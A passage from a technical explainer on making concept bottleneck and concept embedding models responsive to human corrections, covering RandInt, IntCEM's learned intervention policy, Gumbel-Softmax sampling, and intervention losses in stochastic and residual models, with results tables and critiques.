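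This would explain a loss of accuracy on CelebA when few concepts have been replaced, but not when all six have, because replacing them all removes the leaked information whether or not the model trained with RandInt. The model trained with RandInt has had more practice with true values, so it should then do at least as well as the other. A builder who finds that RandInt lowers accuracy can therefore compare the two models with every concept replaced. If the model trained with RandInt is still less accurate, lost leakage cannot be the reason, and the optimisation is a more likely cause.

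Lack of capacity does not fully explain the difference either. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested hybrid CBMs, whose concept layer had as many numbers as a CEM's, most of them unnamed. RandInt did not improve these models as it did CEMs, and CEMs still significantly outperformed them after interventions. In a hybrid CBM, replacing a concept changes one number and leaves the unnamed ones unchanged, so $f$ can still infer the label from them. In a CEM, the extra numbers belong to individual concepts, and an intervention switches a concept's whole vector.

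### How often the model trains without help

Because RandInt draws each concept independently, the chance that it replaces nothing in a training example is $(1 - p_{\text{int}})^k$. At $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$, this gives

$$0.75^6 \approx 0.18 \quad \text{for CelebA}, \qquad 0.75^{112} \approx 10^{-14} \quad \text{for CUB}.$$

About 18% of the CelebA examples therefore match the case where nobody intervenes. On CUB, 300 passes through the training images amount to fewer than two million examples, so the model almost certainly never trains on that case. RandInt replaces 28 of the 112 concepts on average, and between 14 and 42 in more than 99% of examples. Training on CUB therefore covers only the part of the intervention curve where roughly a quarter of the concepts are replaced.

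This could reduce accuracy without intervention, since $f$ always trains with many concepts guaranteed to be correct. But the problem is smaller than the figure of $10^{-14}$ suggests, because replacing a confident, correct prediction changes almost nothing. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM on a random quarter of CUB's concepts, it predicted about 95.5% of the concept values correctly on test images. At that rate, about five of the 112 concepts would be wrong in a typical image. The chance that RandInt leaves all five uncorrected is $0.75^5$, or about 24%. In those examples, the input to $f$ is close to what it would be without replacements. The encoder usually makes fewer mistakes on its training images, which increases the share of such examples. This may be why accuracy without intervention fell only slightly in the test of different $p_{\text{int}}$ values.

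Independent draws also differ from how people intervene on CUB, where they replace a whole group of concepts at once, four on average. In a group of four, RandInt replaces every concept in only one of 256 examples, and some but not all of them in about 68%. It might set "red wings" to 1 and leave "black wings" at 0.7, a contradiction that correcting the whole group would avoid. Drawing once per group would remove this mismatch. Even then, only about one example in 3,150 would have nothing replaced ($0.75^{28}$), so a builder worried about accuracy without intervention could exempt a fixed share of the training examples from replacement. Both changes would add almost nothing to the training time, but the 2022 experiments did not test them.

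Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) criticised RandInt for treating all concepts as equally likely to be replaced and for penalising a wrong label equally no matter how many concepts have been replaced. They proposed IntCEM as an alternative.

### Use in later models

RandInt remains in use despite this criticism. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a variant of the CEM for images and text. The model learns two typical vectors for each concept, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. An intervention replaces the concept's input-dependent vector with the appropriate typical vector.

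Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, also keep $p_{\text{int}}$ at 0.25 in MixCEM, a variant designed to handle unfamiliar inputs. RandInt improves MixCEM much less than it improves a standard CEM. They suggest that another term in the loss, which rewards correct labels when all the concepts have their true values, already has much of the same effect.

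The most recent example is the hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM). Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) developed it in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* to add finer concepts without asking people to label them. They first train a CEM on broad concepts, such as "contains vegetables". They then use sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each vector with a few features from a large learned set, to find recurring patterns in each concept's vectors. A feature that is active only when vegetables are present might correspond to "contains onions". Whether that feature is active for a training image becomes the image's label for a new sub-concept.

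In a HiCEM, each sub-concept has its own vector and probability. The "present" vector of the broad concept is the sum of its sub-concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its probability. The "absent" vector is the same kind of sum, over sub-concepts that occur only when the broad concept is absent. A person can correct either the broad concept or a sub-concept. Confirming "contains onions" sets its probability to 1, sets the other vegetables to 0 and marks "contains vegetables" as present. This rule suits sub-concepts that exclude one another, but the autoencoders can find several in the same image. If a kitchen has both onions and carrots, confirming "contains onions" would wrongly set the probability of "contains carrots" to 0.

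Hill and colleagues trained all their CEMs and HiCEMs with RandInt at 0.25, citing the 2022 result to justify the value. Their setting was quite different from the 2022 one, because they used a fixed, pretrained image model and the number of broad concepts varied greatly between tasks, with two in a task of adding handwritten digits and 55 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Counting only the broad concepts, RandInt at 0.25 leaves 56% of the examples unchanged in the digit task, but only about one in seven million on ImageNet.

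The HiCEMs performed about as well as the CEMs. Without intervention, the HiCEMs reached 74% accuracy on CUB and 78% on ImageNet, compared with 76% and 79% for the CEMs. Correcting the broad concepts helped both kinds of model equally. Both were trained with RandInt, so these results show that RandInt is compatible with a hierarchy of concepts, but not how much it contributed.

Correcting the discovered sub-concepts also usually raised accuracy, although some corrections had no effect or lowered it very slightly. Such corrections could reduce accuracy in a control model with the same structure but no sub-concept labels. RandInt could not have prepared the control model for these corrections because there were no sub-concept values to insert during its training.

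Even in the full HiCEM, the sub-concept values that RandInt treats as true come from an autoencoder and may be wrong. Hill and colleagues asked 20 people whether ImageNet photographs showed the sub-concepts assigned to them. The participants said yes in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for randomly chosen photographs. Some of the disagreement may be due to the sub-concepts' names, which a program also generated. But when a sub-concept label is wrong, RandInt selects the wrong vector, and the label loss then trains that vector on an image it does not apply to.

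## Simulating sequences of interventions with a learned policy

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues raised two objections to RandInt in 2023. It penalises errors equally however many interventions the model has received, so training does not push the model to predict better as interventions accumulate. It also gives every concept the same probability of being replaced, which prepares the model for a person who corrects concepts at random, while a real person would probably start with the doubtful or the most informative ones.

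An alternative is the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), which has the same pairs of vectors and the same label predictor as a CEM, plus a small network called the intervention policy, $\psi$. The policy takes the current mixed vectors and the mask of concepts already replaced, and outputs the probability of each concept being replaced next. On CUB, it adds only about 1% more parameters. During training, the policy picks a sequence of concepts, and the loss depends on the label predictions at the start and end of the sequence. After training, the policy can suggest which concept a person should check next, but the model can also be used without these suggestions, like any other CEM.

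### One training step

For a single photograph from CUB, a training step goes as follows:

1. Run the encoder once to get the two vectors and the probability $\hat{p}_i$ for every concept.
2. Draw a starting mask $\mu^{(0)}$ that selects each concept group with probability $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$, and replace the predictions in those groups with true values.
3. Predict the label. This is the prediction at the start of the sequence.
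4. Draw a length $T$, with every whole number from 1 to $T_{\max}$ equally likely.
5. Run the policy on the current mixed vectors and mask, sample one group from its probabilities, and replace that group with its true values. Do this $T$ times.
6. Predict the label again, at the end of the sequence.
7. Compute the losses and update the encoder, the label predictor and the policy together.

Step 2 applies RandInt to whole groups, so it never leaves a group partly corrected. On CUB, it replaces an average of seven of the 28 groups. With $T_{\max}$ at its final value of 6, the policy then chooses an average of 3.5 more, so a sequence ends with an average of 10.5 groups replaced, or about 38%.

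The sampling in step 5 can pick a group that already has its true values. The mask then stays the same, because the program caps each entry at 1, so the sequence contains fewer than $T$ new replacements. Repeats are unavoidable on CelebA, which has only six concepts, but its sequences still cover a much larger share of the concepts than those on CUB. If the policy repeated a concept only when it had to, a CelebA sequence would end with 4.6 of the six concepts replaced on average, and with all six replaced in about 42% of examples. At test time, the program picks the group with the highest probability among those not yet replaced, instead of sampling.

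### The three losses

The loss for one example is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{roll}}\, L_{\text{roll}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}}\, L_{\text{concept}}.$$

The concept loss $L_{\text{concept}}$ works as it does in a CEM trained with RandInt. The rollout loss $L_{\text{roll}}$ trains the policy. The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ addresses the first objection to RandInt, that errors cost the same however much help the model had. If $\ell_0$ is the label loss at the start of the sequence and $\ell_T$ the label loss at the end, then

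$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\ell_0 + \gamma^T \ell_T}{1 + \gamma^T}.$$

The factor $\gamma$ is normally a little above 1, so a mistake at the end counts for more than a mistake at the start, and the difference grows with the length of the sequence. Take $\gamma = 1.1$ and $T = 6$. Then $\gamma^T \approx 1.77$, and the end of the sequence gets $1.77 / 2.77$, or about 64% of the weight. If the label loss falls from 0.9 to 0.3 along the sequence, the prediction loss is

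$$0.36 \times 0.9 + 0.64 \times 0.3 \approx 0.52.$$

Dividing by $1 + \gamma^T$ makes the two weights add up to 1, so a longer sequence moves weight from the start to the end without increasing the example's total weight.

The starting mask has already replaced some concepts in nearly every CUB example and in most CelebA examples, so the prediction loss mostly compares predictions made with some help to predictions made with more help, not to predictions made without any.

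### Skyline, the rule that the policy imitates

The policy needs examples of good choices, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take from Skyline, a selection rule from *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* that uses the true label. At each step, Skyline tries replacing each remaining group with its true values, runs $f$ on every result, and picks the group that gives the correct label the highest probability. Skyline can't be used in practice because the true label is what the model has to predict. But the labels are available in training, and the search takes fairly little compute because only $f$ has to run again.

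Suppose a model gives a bird's true species a probability of 0.30. Replacing the wing colour would raise this to 0.55, replacing the beak shape would raise it to 0.42, and replacing the size would lower it to 0.28. Skyline picks the wing colour. The rollout loss then penalises the policy according to the probability it gave that choice. Writing $s_t$ for Skyline's choice at step $t$,

$$L_{\text{roll}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \psi_{s_t}.$$

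If the policy gives the wing colour a probability of 0.2, this step contributes $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$. At a probability of 0.6, it would contribute 0.51.

Behavioural cloning means learning by copying another rule's actions. In an IntCEM, the sequence continues from the group the policy sampled, even when Skyline would have chosen another, so the policy trains on the situations its own choices lead to. Translation models are trained on their own output for the same reason.

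*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced Skyline for a different purpose, to estimate how much accuracy any selection rule could gain from a trained model. The estimate is only an approximate upper bound because Skyline looks one step ahead. If two concepts together could identify the species but neither helps alone, Skyline would not favor starting with either. Checking every order would be impossible, since CUB's 28 groups have about $3 \times 10^{29}$ orders.

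Access to the label also gives Skyline an advantage that no policy can learn to match. In MNIST-Add, one of the tasks in the IntCEM experiments, the model sees images of twelve handwritten digits and predicts whether they add up to at least 30. The concepts are the identities of the digits. When Skyline chose which digits to correct, an IntCEM reached an AUC of 100.00% after half were corrected, but 99.51% after all were. Presumably some wrong digit predictions pushed the model towards the right answer, and Skyline did not correct them. A policy without the label can't tell these helpful errors from harmful ones. It can learn at most how often Skyline would choose each group in situations that look alike. On CUB, with a quarter of the groups replaced, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured 99.76% accuracy with Skyline and 94.10% with the learned policy.

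### Passing gradients through a sampled choice

The policy should also learn from the label loss at the end of the sequence, but the sampling in step 5 makes this difficult. If a small update raises the probability of choosing the wing colour from 0.50 to 0.51, a given draw will almost always produce the same group as before. The label loss then stays the same, so it has no useful gradient with respect to the policy's weights.

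*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) offers a way around this that IntCEM uses. Let $\omega_i$ be the logarithm of the probability of group $i$. The method first draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each group, computes the noise $h_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and picks the group with the largest $\omega_i + h_i$. This selects each group with exactly the probability the policy assigns it. All the randomness is now in the noise, and the policy's output is added to it.

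Picking the largest value still has no useful gradient, so Jang and colleagues approximate it with a softmax:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\omega_i + h_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_j + h_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The lower the temperature $\tau$, the closer $y$ is to choosing a single group. For example, suppose three groups have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise values are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives about −0.59, 0.00 and −1.91, so the second group has the largest sum and is chosen. The softmax gives (0.33, 0.59, 0.09) at $\tau = 1$ and roughly (0.003, 0.997, 0.000) at $\tau = 0.1$.

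IntCEM uses the "straight-through" version of this method. The forward calculation uses the definite choice, here (0, 1, 0), and the backward calculation uses the gradient of the soft values. Every simulated intervention therefore replaces a whole group, as a person would, instead of 59% of one group and 33% of another. However, the gradient comes from a slightly different calculation than the prediction does, which biases it. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a lower temperature reduces this bias but makes the gradient noisier. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, whereas IntCEM keeps it at 1. In Jang and colleagues' four comparisons, the straight-through version did somewhat worse than the soft one, so replacing whole groups may reduce the quality of the gradient.

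The intervention formula determines what the policy can learn from the label loss. A CEM mixes its vectors with the coefficient $\mu_i c_i + (1 - \mu_i)\hat{p}_i$, so the mixed vector $\mathbf{m}_i$ changes with the mask at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{m}_i}{\partial \mu_i} = (c_i - \hat{p}_i)\,(\mathbf{c}_i^+ - \mathbf{c}_i^-).$$

The first factor is the encoder's error. For a concept that is present, the factor is 0.9 if the encoder predicted 0.1, but only 0.02 if it predicted 0.98. The direct gradient to the policy therefore comes mostly from concepts that the encoder got wrong. This gradient makes the policy more likely to choose such a concept if correcting it lowers the label loss, and less likely if correcting it raises that loss.

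These gradients can grow very large as they pass back through up to six choices in a row, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues scale them down whenever their overall size exceeds 100.

### What the policy adds to training

To find out whether the learned policy matters in training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained IntCEMs that instead chose the concepts in each sequence at random. They then tested both kinds of model with random interventions, so any difference had to come from training. In the table, MNIST-Add-Incomplete has labels for 8 of the 12 digits, and CUB-Incomplete has 7 of the 28 concept groups. Results are AUC for the two digit tasks and accuracy for the others, in percent.

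| Task | Learned policy, 25% replaced | Random sequences, 25% replaced | Learned policy, all replaced | Random sequences, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | 93.78 | 93.81 | 99.51 | 99.47 |
| MNIST-Add-Incomplete | 90.88 | 90.98 | 94.99 | 95.03 |
| CUB | 88.53 | 88.46 | 99.90 | 99.85 |
| CUB-Incomplete | 78.34 | 78.15 | 96.52 | 96.00 |
| CelebA | 42.25 | 33.45 | 70.02 | 53.39 |

The paper concludes that using a learned policy in training significantly improves performance at test time, but the evidence comes largely from CelebA. On the other four tasks, the versions trained with the learned policy and with random sequences differ by at most 0.2 points when a quarter of the groups are replaced, and by at most about half a point when all of them are. On CUB, training with random sequences already produces essentially all of the improvement over a CEM trained with RandInt, which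 scored 84.08% with a quarter of the groups replaced.

The large gap on CelebA persists when every concept has its true value. The order of intervention then no longer matters, because both models have the same six correct concepts. Those concepts leave four possible classes, and plain CBMs with all six correct reached only 29% to 31%. The gap of almost 17 points must therefore come from information in the vectors about the two attributes that aren't among the concepts, or from how well $f$ uses that information.

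Better practice sequences could explain the gap, but so could the rollout loss. Skyline's choices depend on the true label, so a policy can imitate them better if the vectors it receives contain information about the label. The gradient of the rollout loss can train the encoder to put more of that information in the vectors. This would fit with CelebA being the only task for which the largest weight on the rollout loss, 5 instead of 1, worked best in validation. An incomplete concept set can't be the whole reason, because CUB-Incomplete and MNIST-Add-Incomplete show almost no gap. Training with random sequences while keeping the rollout loss would separate the two explanations.

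### The policy as a guide at test time

A policy that adds little to training could still help a person decide what to check. The next table compares selection rules on the same IntCEMs, with a quarter of the concept groups replaced. CooP is a hand-designed rule that combines a concept's uncertainty with its expected effect on the predicted label. The uncertainty rule picks the concept whose score is closest to 0.5. For the last column, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained the IntCEM and then trained a separate network to imitate Skyline.

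| Task | Random | Learned policy | CooP | Uncertainty | Imitation after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | 93.78 | 94.75 | 93.16 | 94.07 | 93.20 |
| MNIST-Add-Incomplete | 90.88 | 91.69 | 90.09 | 91.03 | 90.18 |
| CUB | 88.53 | 94.10 | 94.68 | 93.37 | 88.43 |
| CUB-Incomplete | 78.34 | 81.71 | 82.34 | 82.20 | 79.06 |
| CelebA | 42.25 | 47.63 | 50.72 | 50.82 | 48.47 |

The learned policy clearly beats random choice on CUB and CelebA. The paper describes it as equal to or better than CooP, which holds for the digit tasks and roughly for CUB, but on CelebA the learned policy is three points behind. Replacing the uncertainty rule is harder to justify, because that rule needs no training, is never more than 0.75 points behind the learned policy in this table, and is 3.2 points ahead on CelebA.

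The learned policy has a practical advantage over CooP. On CUB, it took about 40% less time per query, and CooP also needs two weights that took up to 45 minutes to tune. The faster queries hardly matter when a person needs several seconds to look at a bird's wing, and the uncertainty rule is just as fast as the policy.

On CUB, the separate network trained afterwards did no better than random choice. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as evidence for training the policy together with the model, but the built-in policy had far more data. The separate network learned from 5,000 of Skyline's choices, while the built-in policy learns from about 3.8 million over a typical CUB training run (4,800 training images × 224 epochs × 3.5 choices per image). A fair test would give the separate network as many examples.

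On CUB, the policy often selected the colour of the upper parts or the size of the bird first, but the order of concepts varied considerably with the random seed. Several concepts may be about equally informative, in which case these differences would do no harm. However, they make the order an unreliable ranking of which features matter for identifying birds.

### Choosing the settings

Besides the weight on the rollout loss, IntCEM adds two main settings to a CEM's: the factor $\gamma$ and the maximum length $T_{\max}$. It also keeps RandInt's replacement probability $p_{\text{int}}$, which now controls the starting mask. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied $\gamma$, $T_{\max}$ and $p_{\text{int}}$ on CUB.

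They recommend a $\gamma$ between 1.1 and 1.5 and used 1.1 in most of their experiments. Because $\gamma$ is raised to the power $T$, small changes in $\gamma$ have large effects on long sequences. The table shows the share of the prediction loss that falls on the end of the sequence.

| $\gamma$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 3$ | $T = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 52% | 57% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 77% | 92% |
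| 2.0 | 67% | 89% | 98% |

On CUB, varying $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 2 changed the results little. Higher values slightly lowered accuracy without intervention and slightly raised it after a few interventions. The small effect is surprising because a $\gamma$ of 0.5 penalizes errors less after more interventions, whereas the method is meant to penalize them more. The heavier penalty therefore seems to contribute little on this dataset. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' 2025 experiments with MixCEM, which included IntCEM as a comparison, a search over $\gamma$ values of 1.1 and 1.5 selected 1.5 for CUB, CelebA and both versions of an animal-classification task. The search chose the models with the largest area under the intervention curve, so 1.5 is a reasonable first choice for a builder who expects regular interventions.

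The 2023 paper recommends a $T_{\max}$ between 5 and 10. With a maximum of 1, accuracy rose more slowly as the number of interventions grew. The experiments started with a maximum of 2 and multiplied it by 1.005 at every training step until it reached 6, so that the encoder could learn useful vectors before the longer sequences began. This warm-up takes about 220 steps, or roughly 12 epochs on CUB, in a run of more than 200 epochs.

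The recommended range for $p_{\text{int}}$ is 0 to 0.5. At 0.75, the model again improved more slowly with intervention, probably because the starting mask had already replaced most of the informative concepts and left the policy little to choose from. The lower end of the range is useful for builders who care about accuracy without intervention, because with $p_{\text{int}} = 0$ every sequence starts from the encoder's own predictions, and the first part of the prediction loss measures performance before any concept is replaced.

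If neither the learned policy nor the heavier penalty explains IntCEM's improvement over RandInt on CUB, another difference in the procedure must. Unlike RandInt, IntCEM replaces whole groups of concepts, computes the label loss at two points for each example, and ends its sequences with more concepts replaced. The last difference is unlikely to explain the improvement alone, because RandInt gained little from replacement probabilities above 0.25 in the 2022 test. The paper's comparisons don't separate the effects of the other two.

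### The cost of training

On CUB, an IntCEM took 64.9 seconds per epoch to train and a CEM took 40.8. The IntCEM also needed more epochs on average (224 compared with 174), so it took about 4.0 hours to train in total, compared with 2.0 for the CEM. The difference in epochs is uncertain because the number of epochs varied a great deal between random seeds, and some IntCEMs finished sooner than some CEMs. If both needed the same number of epochs, an IntCEM would take about 60% longer to train.

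The 2025 paper reports timings for both models on six tasks with newer settings. AwA2 contains photographs of 50 animal species, and CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes. The second column gives the number of groups the policy can choose from, or the number of single concepts where there are no groups.

| Task | Choices | CEM, seconds per epoch | IntCEM, seconds per epoch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
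| AwA2-Incomplete | 6 | 108.8 | 144.2 | 1.3 |
| CelebA | 6 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| CUB-Incomplete | 7 | 26.2 | 35.6 | 1.4 |
| CUB | 28 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 1.8 |
| AwA2 | 28 | 82.4 | 150.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 32.4 | 93.9 | 2.9 |

The extra training time rises with the number of choices, as expected, since Skyline has to try every remaining group at every step. The times are only approximate because they come from shared machines. CIFAR-10's images are also very small, so the encoder takes less time and the sequences make up a larger share of the total. Still, someone training a model with a hundred or more ungrouped concepts can expect training to take considerably more than twice as long. The simplest way to reduce this time is to group concepts that are mutually exclusive.

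Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' public code samples one sequence per training step by default. Their MixCEM implementation can also use IntCEM's policy, but does not by default.

### Applying the losses to a plain CBM

The three losses don't require concept vectors, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tried them on jointly trained plain CBMs, using CUB-Incomplete. With sigmoid scores, the losses did not improve accuracy, with or without interventions, and could lower it. With logits, they made the model more accurate than an ordinary logit CBM after many interventions. This is some progress, since correct interventions lowered the ordinary model's accuracy on this task. But results varied widely between seeds when few concepts had been replaced, and with few or no interventions the model was still much less accurate than an IntCEM.

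One reason they give is that a replaced score blocks the gradient of the label loss, because the true value doesn't depend on the image. RandInt has the same problem in a plain CBM, but IntCEM's sequences make it worse. With seven groups, a sequence that avoids repeats ends with about five of them replaced on average. The gradient of the final label loss, which has the larger weight, can then reach the encoder through only about two groups. The number of groups left unreplaced also varies between examples, which may explain why the results were so unstable.

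The gradient still reaches the policy. For sigmoid scores, the value that $f$ receives changes with the mask at the rate $c_i - \hat{c}_i$, which is zero only when the prediction was exactly right. The label predictor also continues to learn, because it has to predict the label from true values at the end of every sequence. Blocked gradients therefore explain why the encoder gains little from these losses, but not why the sigmoid model failed to become more receptive. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also point to the limited capacity of single scores, which can carry little information about the species beyond the 22 named concepts.

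## Adding a loss on the prediction after intervention, without a learned policy

In the IntCEM experiments, random sequences of corrections worked almost as well as a learned policy on four of the five tasks, which gives little evidence that training needs one. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 omit the policy. During training, they replace some or all of the predicted concepts with true values, run the label predictor $f$ again, and add a loss on the new prediction. The designs differ in how many concepts they replace, which parts of the model the loss can change, and whether the loss penalises a wrong label, a prediction that got worse, or any change in the prediction.

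### Averaging the loss over random corrections

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, freeze an already trained CBM and add a small module that describes how the concepts depend on one another, so that correcting one concept can also update related ones.

The extended model treats the concept logits as draws from a multivariate normal distribution. The frozen CBM supplies the mean $\mu$, and the new module supplies the covariance $\Sigma$. If a person corrects concept 1 and its logit becomes $\eta_1'$, the expected logit of concept 2 moves to

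$$\bar{\mu}_2 = \mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{21}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(\eta_1' - \mu_1).$$

Suppose "black breast" has a logit of −1 with variance 1, "black underparts" has a logit of −0.5, and their covariance is 0.6. A person confirms the black breast, and the program sets that concept's logit to 3. The logit for black underparts then rises by $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ to 1.9, and its probability rises from 38% to 87%.

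The module can learn the covariance from ordinary predictions or from simulated corrections. With simulated corrections, the program does the following for each training image:

1. Pick 20% of the concepts at random, about 22 of CUB's 112.
2. Set their logits to values that make the true answer almost certain.
3. Update the distribution of the remaining concepts with the conditioning rule above.
4. Sample logits from the updated distribution, turn them into probabilities $\tilde{p}$, and draw several lists of yes-or-no concept values from those.
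5. Run $f$ on every list and average the outputs to get the label prediction $\tilde{y}$.
6. Compute the concept loss and the label loss.
7. Repeat the whole procedure 20 times with new random picks and average the losses.

With $N = 20$ repetitions, the loss for one image is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[L_C\big(\tilde{p}^{(n)}, c\big) + \lambda_1 L_Y\big(\tilde{y}^{(n)}, y\big)\Big] + \lambda_2 R(\Sigma),$$

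where $R$ discourages unnecessary dependencies between concepts. This rewards a covariance that turns 22 correct answers into good predictions of the other 90 concepts and of the label. The label predictor stays frozen, so the loss can improve how a correction spreads but not how $f$ responds to it. Averaging over 20 picks makes the gradient less noisy than a single pick would, and using more than 20 brought no further benefit.

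The table shows the results on CUB. The two middle columns give the average accuracy along the intervention curve. A stochastic CBM has the same kind of covariance, but all its parts train together from the start.

| Model | Accuracy without intervention | Average along the curve, least certain concept first | Average along the curve, random order | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 67.4% | 95.5% | 89.3% | 2.0 hours |
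| Stochastic CBM | 65.5% | 96.7% | 90.9% | 2.3 hours |
| Added covariance, no simulated corrections | 68.4% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 12 minutes |
| Added covariance, simulated corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 88.5% | 3.9 hours |

Most of the improvement over the original CBM comes from adding the covariance. Simulated corrections add about another quarter of a point when the program corrects the least certain concepts first, and they barely reduce accuracy without intervention. However, they make training the module 19 times slower, so it takes longer than training the original CBM, which removes much of the advantage of using a small add-on.

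When concepts are corrected in random order at test time, training with simulated corrections lowers the average by more than two points, to below the original CBM's. This is surprising because the training also picks concepts at random. The average concept accuracy along the curve also fell, from 96.6% to 95.5%, which is below the original CBM's. The corrected concepts are right by definition, so the corrections must have pushed other concepts towards wrong values.

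The fixed number of corrections may be responsible. The module always trains with 22 concepts corrected, while an intervention curve runs from none to all 112. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest varying the number in future work. The module also depends on how the program enters a correction. If the test sets logits to the 5th or 95th percentile instead of the near-certain values used in training, the average under the uncertainty rule falls from 97.1% to 90.4%. Without simulated corrections in training, the same change lowers the average by only 0.15 points.

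### A loss on the fully corrected prediction

A cheaper option is to replace every concept at once. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes the endpoint loss, named for the right-hand end of the intervention curve:

$$L_{\text{int}} = L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big),$$

where $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the encoder's output after an intervention has set all the concepts to their true values. The builder adds this term, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_{\text{int}}$, to the usual label and concept losses. It rewards a correct label when every concept is right. It requires only one more run of $f$ per example, and adding it to a CEM lengthened training by about 10%.

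In a plain CBM, the endpoint loss is the label loss from independent training, so adding it to joint training trains $f$ on both predicted and true concept values. The loss is more useful when the model has a residual side channel, such as the unnamed variables of a hybrid CBM. The side channel can carry information missing from an incomplete concept set, and the endpoint loss trains it to carry information that helps $f$ predict the label even when all the concepts are correct.

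Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the 22-concept version of CUB, using a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed variables. Trained in the usual way, the model hardly responded to interventions. With the endpoint loss at a weight of 5, its accuracy rose strongly as the program corrected concepts. It also reached 73.3% accuracy without intervention, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. RandInt had not achieved this in earlier experiments with hybrid models.

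The endpoint loss also changed the label predictor's weights. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid model and in the independent CBM. On average, 4.3 of the five matched when the hybrid model was trained with the endpoint loss, and 2.0 matched when it was trained without it. Two independent CBMs trained with different random seeds shared 4.5 on average. The endpoint loss therefore led the hybrid model to use the named concepts in nearly the same way as a model whose label predictor has no other inputs.

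### Why a larger side channel needs the loss more

An ordinary side channel stays fixed when a person corrects a concept, so the correction can make the prediction worse. Verghese and colleagues prove this with a construction in which the label is a number, $Y = C + bU$, where $C$ is a named concept, $U$ is an unnamed factor, and both are 0 or 1. The side channel records only whether the predicted concept differs from $U$, and $f$ computes $U$ from the side channel and the predicted concept.

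Take $b = 3$ and an image with $C = U = 1$, so the right answer is 4. The encoder wrongly predicts $C = 0$, and the side channel records "different". From these, $f$ infers that $U = 1$ and predicts 3, which is off by 1. A person then corrects $C$ to 1. The side channel still records "different", so $f$ infers that $U = 0$ and predicts 1, which is off by 3. Increasing $b$ can make the error after the correction arbitrarily large.

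Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by letting corrections update the side channel. Their model puts the concepts and the side variables into one normal distribution and applies the same conditioning rule as the post-hoc model above. Confirming "black breast" can therefore shift a side variable that tends to vary with it. If $\hat{r}_c$ stands for the side variables after this update, the intervention loss is

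$$L_{\text{int}} = L_Y\big(f([c, \hat{r}_c]),\, y\big).$$

It rewards a correct label from the true concepts together with the updated side channel. In the experiments it had a weight of 1.

With 20 side variables, the loss did not noticeably reduce accuracy without intervention on any of four tasks, and it raised that accuracy from 64.4% to 68.2% on the 22-concept version of CUB. A stochastic CBM without a side channel reached 49.0% on that version. With every concept corrected, the model trained with the loss exceeded 90%. A linear classifier given only the true concepts achieved 84.9%, so the side channel must have contributed information that the concepts lack.

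Marcou and colleagues then increased the side channel to 500 variables on the same task. Without the intervention loss, the model with 20 side variables had improved as the program corrected concepts, but the model with 500 hardly improved. With the loss, both models improved substantially as concepts were corrected, and their intervention curves were similar. Concept accuracy was about the same in all four cases, so the difference came from how much the corrected concepts affected the label.

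A large side channel makes the concept scores redundant because it is computed from the same image and can reproduce all the information about the species that the scores contain. Nothing in ordinary training then favors giving the scores much weight in $f$, and if their weight is small, correcting them has little effect on the prediction. A channel with 20 variables can reproduce less of this information, so $f$ still relies on the concepts.

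The intervention loss changes this because it is computed with $f$ receiving true concept values, which are right even where the encoder is wrong. A label predictor that gives them little weight now has a higher loss. A large network could still avoid using them by memorising its training images. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training tends to find simpler solutions, and it is simpler to read a concept from the input that always holds its true value than to encode it again elsewhere.

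The update to the side channel may matter less than the loss. The 500-variable model had that update both with and without the loss, but failed to respond to corrections without the loss. Marcou and colleagues note that concepts and side variables can rise and fall together from one image to the next but have little covariance within a single image. The conditioning rule uses only the covariance within the image, so in that case a correction barely changes the side channel.

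The same idea works without a built-in bottleneck. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) take a pretrained network and train a probe, a small model that predicts concepts from one of the network's layers. To intervene, they change that layer's activations as little as possible until the probe's output agrees with the person's concept values. They then fine-tune the later layers on the label loss after such changes, which they call fine-tuning for intervenability. On chest X-rays, the original network did not respond to corrections, but the fine-tuned one did and outperformed a CBM. Fine-tuning also raised the network's AUC without intervention from 0.789 to 0.808.

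### Penalising corrections that make the prediction worse

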